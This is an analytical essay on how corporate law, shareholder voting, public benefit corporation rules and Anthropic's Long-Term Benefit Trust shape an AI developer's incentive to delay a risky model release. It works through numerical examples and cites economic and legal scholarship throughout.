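A company may spend too little on safety even when it can pay every claim against it. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) begins with a desert town that has a single seller of fresh produce. Heat sometimes ruins the stock, and better refrigeration makes this less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a day without spoilage the seller earns $100 and the customers get food worth $60 more to them than they paid. A refrigerator that costs $12 a day would cut the chance of spoilage by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $16 a day to the town as a whole but only $10 to the seller, so the seller does not buy the refrigerator. The customers have no grounds to sue, because the seller never promised to supply them.

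In the general model, a company can spend money on maintenance, testing or design to make a good outcome more likely. A profit-maximising manager compares this spending with the profit that the good outcome would add. But a good outcome also changes prices and wages, and Magill and colleagues prove that consumers and workers, taken together, gain from it. The company therefore invests too little. This happens even if it charges a competitive price, so the problem is separate from monopoly pricing. The result holds only if the company is big enough for its success or failure to move prices or wages.

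Magill and colleagues propose that managers maximise the sum of profit, the consumers' gain and the workers' gain. In their model, this leads to the efficient amount of safety if there is only one company. They prefer it to a government subsidy because an outside agency would struggle to tell spending on safety from the ordinary costs of production. This is a serious problem in an AI company, where the same engineer may work on making a model both more capable and more reliable. When there are competitors, however, managers following this rule spend too much on avoiding failure, because they ignore the fact that customers can turn to a rival if the company fails. Giving the gains of consumers and workers somewhat less weight than profit can then improve the result.

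The model gives little support to the idea that directors should weigh the interests of everyone in the world. Magill and colleagues limit their proposal to groups close to the company and think government can deal better with harm to people spread across the economy. Employees of an AI developer may know far more than a regulator about its safety work, but including their gains in the company's objective would not account for the losses of the people an accident would hurt.

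A wider objective is hard to enforce even for customers and workers. In 2001, the economist Jean Tirole shared the worry that it gives managers an excuse for almost anything. According to Magill and colleagues, Tirole accepted that the externalities of large companies might make a stakeholder approach more appropriate, but he saw no good way to measure what customers and workers gain or lose, because there is no equivalent of a share price for them.

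Magill and colleagues try to supply the missing prices by having people trade the right to buy from the company and the right to work for it. The price of each right would measure how much its holders gain. This measure is accurate if everyone values the right equally. If people differ, the price reflects the gain to the person who values the right least, so it understates the total gain. Such a market could not price protection from a catastrophe, because the developer cannot make the world safe for people who hold a right and leave it dangerous for everyone else.

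Managers also need a reason to pursue the wider goal. If they can secretly divert safety money to their own use, their bonus for a good outcome must rise with what society as a whole stands to lose, not just shareholders. Suppose managers could gain just one cent from each dollar they diverted. Under Magill and colleagues' formula, guarding against a $1,000bn harm would then require a bonus of at least $10bn. No board is likely to offer that, so an AI developer with a wider goal would have to rely on its managers' consciences or on close supervision.

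### When shareholders gain from a public loss

Shareholders can also profit from decisions that leave society as a whole worse off, as in the earlier example of a data centre that harms its neighbours. Goo (2026), in *Is Shareholder Profit Maximization Efficient?*, gives figures for a company that switches to cheaper materials and a dirtier process. Leaving aside the costs of regulation, its profit rises from 200 to 400 while its value to society falls from 200 to 100.

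Regulation is supposed to prevent this, but *Private Profits and Public Business* (Kovvali and Macey, 2025) describes industries in which the government struggles to make companies bear their losses. Once a contractor has half built a warship, replacing the contractor may cost so much that the government pays for the overruns. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from risky lending, but if the bank is about to fail, the government may rescue it to prevent a financial crisis. North Carolina's regulators allowed the utility Duke Power to recover the costs of coal ash spills from its customers. Mergers between defence contractors can raise their share prices partly because the government then has fewer bidders to choose from.

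An AI developer could reach a similar position if armed forces or hospitals came to depend on its models. This would weaken liability where it looked sufficient, because a developer that has grown large enough to pay for an accident can also be one whose assets the government is less willing to take. Suppose a developer worth $1,000bn faces the original choice, with a possible harm of $1,000bn and a delay that costs $10bn. Under full liability, the delay saves its shareholders $15bn, so the developer waits. If shareholders expect the government to step in after an accident and leave them with half of their investment, the delay saves them only $7.5bn, so the developer releases the model.

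Kovvali and Macey conclude that governments should take a more direct part in running such companies. Their suggestions include tougher merger reviews, a say in the hiring, firing and pay of executives, and perhaps wider representation on boards. They accept that officials may lack the expertise or use these powers for political ends, and that good executives may stay away. Their argument shows that shareholders' incentives are poor in these industries, but not that officials' incentives would be better.

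### Whether the fault lies with the law

Many defenders of shareholder value would accept most of this and blame the law. Michael Jensen, whom Goo quotes, said that maximising profit leads to an efficient result "provided there are no externalities". On this view, if a delay costing $10bn would avoid $15bn of harm, the legislature should require the delay or tax the early release, and the company can go on maximising profit under the new rule. Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that promises to stakeholders will delay laws of this kind. Fox and Patel (2024), in *Investor Preferences and Corporate Behavior*, have a related worry that making managers more receptive to shareholders who want to sacrifice profit would draw political energy away from the public political process, where they think it achieves more.

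This reply is strong. A rule that requires safety work before release binds a $100bn company as firmly as a $1,500bn one, because it applies before any harm occurs. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a reason not to rely on liability alone, and Shavell lists safety regulation and criminal penalties among the remedies. A government can also avoid the free-rider problem, since it can impose the rule without collecting $1.25 from everyone on earth.

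But the government has to know what to require. In the release example, everyone knows the chance of an accident with and without the delay. In reality, the developer's staff would probably have the best estimate, and even that might be poor. Some of the obstacles to bargaining reappear in politics. The developer could spend almost $10bn on defeating the rule and still be better off, while each member of the public has $1.87 at stake and little reason to follow the debate. People in other countries and future generations have no vote. Even if the law ought to deal with the risk, directors still need a way to decide what to do about a release next month if the law has not dealt with it.

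Economists call a policy *second-best* when it makes sense only because a better one is unavailable. *Toward a Dynamic View of Corporate Purpose* (Lund, 2023) applies this idea to company law. Putting shareholders first is likely to serve society well if the government regulates externalities, keeps markets competitive and responds to inequality. When it fails to, the case for stakeholder governance is stronger. Lund shows that American opinion moved towards wider duties for companies after the stock market crash of 1929 and back towards shareholders after the economic stagnation and inflation of the 1970s. This history makes it hard to see shareholder value as the end point of company law, though it does not prove that each change made people better off.

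Even a better case for stakeholder governance may not be good enough. If a developer can pay for any harm it is likely to cause, and courts would reliably make it pay, then maximising profit already leads it to delay a release when it should. Changing the norm would then only give managers more excuses. Where the law leaves a large gap, changing the norm helps only if somebody in the company has the power to order a delay and a reason to use it. It also does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model during the delay.

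The change also has costs, and the example roughly shows how large they can be before they outweigh the benefit. In the $1,000bn case, the delay produces a net gain of $5bn, so society would be worse off if the wider duty led managers to waste more than that. In the $10,000bn case, the net gain is $100bn, so the change would be worthwhile even if managers wasted almost a fifteenth of the company's value. The change could also make legislation less likely. Suppose that a law covering ten developers, each facing the $1,000bn case, would produce a net gain of $50bn. If the new norm at one company made that law ten percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss of $5bn would cancel out the gain from the delay.

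These figures support an exception for rare and very large harms over a general duty to balance everyone's interests. The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff takes a similar position. He would keep the traditional focus on shareholders but let managers depart from it when the effects on others are large, provided they publish a statement of the social benefits alongside the financial accounts. In the release example, the developer would report that it had given up $10bn of profit to avoid $15bn of expected harm. But the $15bn depends on estimates of the chance of an accident, and the managers who made those estimates would be using them to defend their own decision.

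## Letting shareholders choose safety over profit

Karpoff would let managers give up profit when the benefit to others is large, while Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales would let shareholders decide. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they accept Friedman's premise that managers work for the owners, but point out that owners have moral concerns as well as financial ones. Someone who pays extra for an electric car may also want the companies they own shares in to give up some profit to avoid harm. They argue that managers should therefore maximise *shareholder welfare*, meaning what shareholders want all things considered. One way to find this out is to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy.

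Friedman argued that companies should make money and shareholders should do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree about gifts to charity, since a shareholder can give the money as well as the company can. They disagree when the activity that makes the profit also causes harm that is hard to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder could spend the dividends on campaigning for gun control, but it may be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

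The harm from an AI release, like the harm from the magazines, is often hard to separate from the profit. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, shareholders can't use their dividends to recall the pathogen. But they could pay in advance for vaccines and disease surveillance, so the harm is partly separable. In the release example, where a delay costs the developer $10bn and spares outsiders $15bn of expected harm, Friedman's division of labour would still work if shareholders could buy the same protection for $10bn or less. Each shareholder would prefer the others to pay, though. A vote solves this problem because the result binds all shareholders, including those who voted against it. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare such a vote to a tax.

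### How much an investor has to care

Suppose an investor owns a share *s* of the developer and puts a weight *w* on other people's gains and losses. A weight of 0 means complete selfishness, and a weight of 1 means that a dollar to a stranger counts as much as a dollar of the investor's own. The delay costs this investor *s* times $10bn. Everyone else gains $15bn in avoided harm, less the $10bn(1 − *s*) that the other shareholders lose. In billions of dollars, the investor votes for the delay if

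w × (15 − 10(1 − s)) > 10s

For a small shareholder, this roughly means that *w* times $5bn must exceed *s* times $10bn. Someone who owns one millionth of the company would lose $10,000 and needs a weight of only 0.000002. A founder with 1.4 percent would lose $140 million and needs a weight of about 0.03. A sole owner needs a weight of 0.67. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if most investors are well diversified and care even slightly about others, a vote will produce the efficient decision.

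They illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic waste called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and avoided about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of the company, though there is no evidence that they took part in the decision. Their share of the cost would have been $3.8 million, so they would have favoured burning the waste only if they put a weight above roughly 0.01 on the harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The large shareholder here has the strongest reason to pollute, although company law usually treats large shareholders as a useful check on managers.

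The 2017 paper's answer is much less encouraging. Hart and Zingales assumed that investors feel responsible only for a share of the harm proportional to their stake. The holder of one millionth of the company would then compare a loss of $10,000 with $15,000 of harm, and would need a weight of 0.67, as would every other shareholder, whatever their stake. Hart and Zingales made this assumption to stop concern for others from outweighing a small shareholder's interest in profit. They and Broccardo dropped it in the 2022 paper, calling it ad hoc.

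The case for voting depends heavily on which assumption is closer to how people think. Under the later one, almost anyone who isn't entirely selfish would vote for the delay, while under the earlier one, only people who would give up at least 67 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm would. Broccardo and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that people's concern may not grow in proportion to the good they do. If so, a gain of $5bn would sway a small investor less than the later assumption implies.

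An investor with a small stake also loses little by voting for a bad policy. If the delay cost $30bn and still avoided only $15bn of harm, it would be wasteful. But an investor with one millionth of the company would lose only $30,000. If they considered the victims but not the other shareholders, they would vote for the delay as long as they gave the harm to victims a weight above 0.000002. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that such voters would push companies too far.

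### Amoral drift

A company may not keep prioritising safety even if its shareholders favour it. Hart and Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for a company's gradual loss of its social aims under market pressure. Their main example of this pressure is a takeover.

Suppose the developer has a billion shares, worth $100 each if it releases the model now and $90 each if it waits. The board has decided to wait. A bidder who cares only about money offers $96 for every share and announces that, once it has a majority, it will force out the remaining holders at $93. A small shareholder knows their decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, they get $96 by selling and $93 by holding on. If it fails, selling gets them $96 for a share they can buy back for $90. Selling is better either way, so everyone sells, including people who would have voted for the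 delay. The bidder cancels the delay and makes $4 a share.

Bidders don't do the reverse and buy a reckless company to make it wait, because they would have to pay at least $100 for shares that would then be worth $90. Hart and Zingales think that even people who would vote for the delay would rarely pay for it this way, because they feel responsible for harm they help to choose but not for harm they fail to prevent.

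This version of the drift is mostly historical. Delaware courts have made it very hard to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price, and a poison pill in effect obliges a bidder to win a vote first. Activist investors also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise financial value. But that belief has more legal support than Hart and Zingales allow. In the Meta case, Laster wrote that directors must seek to maximise the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders, and he did not count stockholders' moral satisfaction as part of that value.

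### Selling the shares instead

Investors who dislike what a company does often sell their shares. Broccardo and colleagues compare selling with voting in a model where many identical companies each choose between a clean and a dirty way of working. When concerned investors sell, the share price dips and less concerned investors buy. If every company faced the choice in the release example and 30 percent of investors refused to hold those that released early, each company's value would fall by only $3bn, and fewer than 30 percent of the companies would choose to wait.

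Investors who sell also give up some return, so they must care a good deal about other people's welfare. In the release example, nobody sells unless some investors give others' welfare a weight of at least 0.5, and all the companies wait only if every investor gives it that much weight. A shareholder vote needs only a majority who give it a weight of 0.000002. If enough investors are committed to selling, they may even push companies into a delay that does more harm than good.

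The evidence mostly suggests that shareholders influence companies more by making proposals than by selling their shares. The campaign to sell South African shares under apartheid had no measurable effect on share prices. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma found that companies facing proposals from environmental investors cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. But the chance of an AI accident is much harder to measure than toxic releases, so shareholders would find it harder to tell whether an AI developer had done what they asked.

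Selling shares and boycotting have some advantages over voting. A committed minority can refuse to invest even when most shareholders are selfish and a vote would achieve nothing. A boycott also makes news each time a famous person joins it. And Broccardo and colleagues expect boycotts by workers to succeed more often than boycotts by customers when the workers are hard to replace, as leading AI researchers are.

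### Whether AI companies restrained the wrong people

Hart and Zingales had in mind a founder about to sell a company to thousands of strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, with no scattered shareholders to fear, and they paid some of their most important employees and suppliers partly in equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls such people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. The chapter takes this as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they weakened their shareholders.

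OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money. Between two sales of staff shares about a year apart, the company's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion, and after Altman's dismissal some outside investors considered marking their shares down to zero. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without it. The nonprofit board owed investors no duty to make money, but this did not protect it from the employees or Microsoft.

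The chapter suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over several years, as judged by an outside body. But such awards usually run for about three years, and a researcher's work may contribute to a danger that appears much later. Another idea is for the company to raise money through bonds it need not repay if it meets its social goals, and to pay suppliers and staff in cash. According to the chapter, there are probably too few investors willing to lend on those terms. It concludes that citizens who take the danger seriously should not leave it to private arrangements.

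The diagnosis of OpenAI is persuasive, but giving shareholders more power wouldn't necessarily have helped. The shareholders of a private AI company are mostly venture capital funds, technology companies and staff, and the voting formula is least favourable to safety when a few owners hold large stakes. Small, diversified investors can usually buy in only when the company lists its shares. At Anthropic they did so in November 2026, after the founders and the trust had already secured most control.

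Employees are a harder case for the theory. Someone with $10 million of shares in a $100bn developer would lose $1 million from the delay, but would need a weight of only about 0.0002 to vote for it. If people in that position still oppose safety measures, they must care about money more than the formula assumes or doubt the estimates of harm. The behaviour of OpenAI's staff doesn't test this, because nobody asked them to choose between a stated loss of profit and a stated reduction in risk.

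### Investors who own a share of everything

Some investors may have a purely financial reason to want the delay. A *universal owner* is an investor so diversified that harm one company does to the economy lowers the value of the investor's other holdings. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) developed the argument for large banks after the financial crisis. A bank's failure can damage companies throughout a diversified portfolio, so most of the bank's own shareholders would want it to take fewer risks than its managers do. Armour and Gordon's 2012 lecture, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, had listed three conditions for share value to track social welfare: an efficient stock market, investors who can diversify away the risks of a company's projects, and laws that make companies bear their social costs. The last two do not hold when a very large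 bank fails. Armour and Gordon proposed making directors and officers of such banks personally liable, because the business judgment rule encourages them to take too much risk.

In the release example, even a purely self-interested investor who owns the same fraction of every company would want the delay if more than $10bn of the $15bn of avoided harm would otherwise fall on the other companies. In the larger case from the previous section, where a delay costing $50bn avoids $150bn of harm, the investor would want the delay if more than a third of the harm would fall on them. An AI accident that shut down banks and power grids might well do that much damage to other companies, but a pandemic that mostly killed people too poor to buy much from listed companies might not.

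A universal owner's interests can also conflict with the public's. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that a company takes business from its rivals when it expands its output. An investor who owns shares in all of them may prefer that they produce less and charge more. A fund with shares in every leading AI developer would have the same reason to favour restraint, even where it made nobody safer.

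James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta, tried to turn the argument into a legal duty. He claimed that because most of Meta's public shareholders were diversified, its directors had to avoid profits that came at the expense of the wider economy. He also claimed that directors with much of their wealth in Meta stock had a conflict of interest, so they should have to prove in court that their decisions were fair. As a fallback, he proposed trying the rule only on companies large enough to affect the whole economy. Laster dismissed the case. He noted that even scholars who favour stewardship on behalf of whole portfolios, including Gordon and John Coffee, do not say that directors owe diversified investors such a duty. They argue that investors should press for policies that benefit their whole portfolios, and that the law will protect directors who agree.

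CLS Blue Sky Blog published a complaint that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt even on that freedom. But Laster also described how a company could adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. Its charter could, for instance, require the directors to run the business for the benefit of diversified investors. The obstacle is that founders and early backers usually write the charter, and their wealth is seldom diversified.

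### Who would cast the votes

At a company with a controlling founder, a shareholder vote mostly reflects what the founder wants. At Meta's 2022 annual meeting, the board opposed four proposals about wider harms, including one that asked for a report on whether the company put its own returns ahead of healthy social and environmental systems. Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any of them. If Meta faced the release example, he would need a weight of about 0.21 to choose the delay, because he owns 13.6 percent of the company. That is roughly 100,000 times the weight needed by someone who owns one millionth. However, Hart and Zingales list unequal voting rights among the ways a founder who cares about safety can resist amoral drift. Under founder control, the outcome therefore depends on the character of one person, whom the other shareholders cannot outvote.

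Where no founder has control, funds hold most of the votes. Fund managers often think that their duty to clients is purely financial, so they may vote for profit when their clients would not. Hart and Zingales propose that managers poll their clients, or offer funds that promise to vote a particular way. BlackRock, one of the largest fund managers, has begun to let some investors direct their own votes. Without measures like these, a manager who votes for safety may only be using other people's savings to act on a personal opinion.

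Shareholders also have to get a question onto the ballot. In 1951, a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses, and regulators later allowed companies to leave out matters of "ordinary business". Regulators relaxed this rule in the 1970s for questions of significant public policy, but companies and shareholders still fight over which questions qualify. Support for environmental and social proposals grew quickly for a while. Broccardo and colleagues report that 3 percent of them won a majority in 2016, and 20 percent in the first half of 2021.

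A political backlash followed, and in 2023 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said that the firm was not the "environmental police". ImpactAlpha's *Corporations’ new era of ‘management primacy’ undermines shareholders and other stakeholders*, an opinion piece by the head of an investors' alliance, describes companies trying, as 2026 began, to make shareholder proposals harder to file and easier to dismiss. Exxon had already sued its own investors over climate proposals. The piece is advocacy, but the backlash is consistent with Kahan and Rock's warning that opponents of a company's social policy may object, as Friedman did, that the policy bypasses democracy.

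Shareholders are also richer than most of the people at risk, and they live in fewer places. Broccardo and colleagues assume that investors count harm to everyone on earth, but accept that people tend to care more about their own community. That preference could reverse the result. Suppose all the developer's shareholders are Americans who care only about other Americans, and an accident would harm everyone equally. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so only $0.6bn of the $15bn of avoided harm would count, against a loss of $10bn to American shareholders. They would vote against the delay no matter how much they cared about other Americans.

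Finally, shareholders need to know what they are voting on. Broccardo and colleagues assume in their model that everyone knows the size of the harm, but they concede that managers probably know more than investors and may not share investors' aims. Shareholders could hardly vote on each new AI model in the weeks before its release. They could instead vote on a standing rule, such as six months of safety work for any AI model above a certain capability level, and leave managers to apply it. Managers would then decide which AI models were above that level, unless the rule gave the decision to someone else.

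## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

When shareholders vote for a standing safety rule, managers still have to apply it, and shareholder-elected directors still supervise the managers. A company can go further, as Anthropic has, by writing the public's interests into its directors' duties and letting people with no financial stake in the company choose directors.

The case for changing directors' duties starts with the harm that liability fails to deter. In the release example, a delay costs shareholders $10bn and saves them too little in damages to justify it, even though it spares outsiders $15bn of expected harm. Directors of an ordinary corporation who wanted to wait would have to argue that waiting eventually helps shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give the outsiders' losses as their reason.

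But directors who are free to protect the public still need a reason to do it, and in most PBCs only shareholders can vote them out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to the other people affected. The company therefore created the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company that elects a majority of its board. The trust is a *mission guardian*, meaning a person or body inside a company's structure with power to put the company's mission above investors' returns. Unlike a founder with shares, a trustee who helps to stop the release loses no money by it.

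### What Delaware's statute requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and sections 362 to 367 of its General Corporation Law contain the rules. Under section 362, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be of almost any kind, including artistic, religious or economic, as long as someone other than the stockholders gains. The insurer Lemonade names insurance with charitable giving built in, and the eyewear company Warby Parker names access to eye care, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

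A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. Section 363 used to require a special majority of stockholders to approve the change, but Delaware removed that requirement in 2020. The change now needs approval only from the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

The central rule, in section 365, requires directors to balance the stockholders' money, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but it does not set the weight of each. In the release example, a director who counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as 50 cents would release the model, because the harm then counts as $7.5bn, less than the $10bn cost of waiting. A director who counts it as 70 cents would wait, because the harm then counts as $10.5bn. Both have balanced the interests, and the statute does not favour either decision.

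Courts will rarely overturn the directors' decision. A decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule. A board that released the model could point to the patients and businesses that would use it, and a board that waited could point to the 2 percent chance of an accident. A judge would almost certainly accept either explanation.

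The word "disinterested" also excludes fewer people than it seems to, because under section 365 owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had about 245 million shares in September 2026, counting certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20bn at the offer price of $83, but he can still vote on a release as a disinterested director. Most Delaware charters also protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and section 365 lets that protection cover a failure to balance if the director had no conflict of interest.

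Public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes more difference when the company is for sale. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that PBCs do not have to get the highest reasonable price for their stock, CNA reported. The directors of Revlon, which was not a PBC, had to seek that price. Anthropic's board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer with a better safety record.

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has chosen to measure the company's progress, facts about its progress under those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. Nobody has to audit the report, and the company has to make it public only if its charter or bylaws require it. Some PBCs also seek certification from B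 Lab, a nonprofit that examines companies' social and environmental practices.

Finally, section 367 limits who can go to court over the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million in stock. Listing therefore made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2 percent would have cost about $22bn. The $2 million threshold requires only about 24,000 shares at that price.

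### What a harmed outsider can do

Suppose Anthropic's board approves a release after a hurried discussion, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company's conduct has materially affected the hospital and its patients, so the directors should have considered their interests. But section 365 also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of an interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct, so the hospital cannot sue them for weighing those interests badly. The hospital also has no vote, and the statute gives it no right to see the report.

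Like the victim of any other company, the hospital can sue Anthropic for negligence, if it can prove that the release caused the damage, and it can complain to a regulator or a prosecutor. It can also try to persuade shareholders with $2 million of stock to sue over how the board balanced competing interests. Buying that stock after the attack would probably not help the hospital, because someone who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision. If the shareholders won, a court might award damages to the company or order the board to reconsider, but the hospital would get nothing.

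A charity that feared a future release would be in a slightly better position. It could buy $2 million of shares in advance and ask a judge to stop a decision that the directors had made without informing themselves. It would be one of the first to try, and very few cases have interpreted the PBC rules. The online marketplace Etsy cited this uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not adopting the form.

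### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, 2026, divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Any share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
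| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to thezvi, Google and Amazon are among the holders of Class N stock. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner cannot gain influence over Anthropic by buying more Class N stock.

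The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent however many new shares Anthropic issues. They hold that power while together owning only about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Amodei therefore has much less power on his own than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus.

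The board has seven seats. Holders of Class A and Class F elect three directors, so the founders decide who fills those seats and whether to re-elect them. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board, hold two of the three. The trust elects the other four, the Class T directors, but can choose only three of them on its own. According to an Associated Press article carried by La Nación, the trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders expect to control that committee.

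Daniela Amodei can sit on the nominating committee because Anthropic is a *controlled company*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, as The Standard reported. The trust's power over the board therefore allowed the company to put a founder on the committee that limits that power.

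The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members when Anthropic filed were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic noted when the trust appointed Narasimhan that he had overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with products that need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. Neither man made his career in AI research, and two part-time directors will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

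If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it, ending founder control. An earlier report on the plan, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, said that at least three founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares. Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

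Anthropic warned investors that its board might not settle conflicts in favour of shareholders, and that the company could delay or abandon profitable opportunities. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that it also warned that its governance structure could obstruct a takeover or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders. Anthropic gave the public no firmer promise, telling investors in the same document that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

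### When the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic faces the release example. Amodei wants to release the model now, and the trustees want six months of safety work.

The trustees can start by telling him so. Advising the board and leadership is part of the trust's job, as Anthropic said when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee. But Amodei does not have to take the advice, and the trustees cannot order a delay or dismiss him. A company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (December 2023) that the trust could not remove the chief executive "or any other employee". This was still true when Anthropic filed to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

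The trustees need four votes on the board to delay the release. If Amodei, his sister and the third director elected by the founders all want the release, all four Class T directors must vote against it to stop it. These directors are not obliged to follow the trustees' wishes. They have to inform themselves and balance the interests as they see them, and one of them might honestly conclude that the model is safe enough. If all four want the delay, they can order it, and like the majority of any board, they can replace a chief executive who defies them.

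If only three of them want it, the release goes ahead by four votes to three unless the trustees can change the board. If the director who disagrees with the trustees is one of the three whom the trust controls alone, they can replace that director, though the company might release the model while they look for someone else. If it is the seventh director, they need the nominating committee's consent, which means asking the founders to help defeat their own chief executive. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

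The founders may disagree. If four of them sided with the trustees, they could use the Class F share to elect new people to the three general seats, and Amodei could lose his seat on the board. His position is secure against the trust only while three other founders support him.

If the trustees did win, a shareholder could sue over the lost $10bn, but the directors' decision would easily pass the test in section 365. The staff are a greater threat than a lawsuit. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it gave way within days when employees and Microsoft opposed it. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients and investors at the time that this could not happen at his company, TIME reported. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. When TheWrap asked her whether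 it could happen there, she replied, "Yes, I think we could." Israel was right that the trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves, but the directors they elect could, and those directors could then face similar opposition from employees and suppliers.

### How the trust changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave it power in stages. That December, the trust could elect one of five directors, and the company's spokesperson said it would eventually elect three, which would have been enough to win any vote. On the larger board of 2026, the trust still controls three seats alone, but those three are now a minority, and it needs the founders' cooperation to fill a fourth. Anthropic can accurately say that the trust elects a majority of the board, but the trust has less independent power than the company described in 2023.

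Its membership has changed too. The early trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The chair is now Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, and later appointees include Cuéllar, the security expert Richard Fontaine and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic highlighted Bernanke's role in handling the 2008 financial crisis, which is useful experience for anyone who may have to act quickly with poor information. Even so, thezvi concludes from the S-1 that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In the release example, such trustees would be well placed to notice that executives were ignoring a warning, but would need someone else to tell them whether the chance of an accident was 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

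Anthropic explained in 2023 that, because the trust was an experiment, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might overrule the trustees. If a few big investors had held enough votes, the trustees would have kept their power only as long as they did nothing that cost those investors much money.

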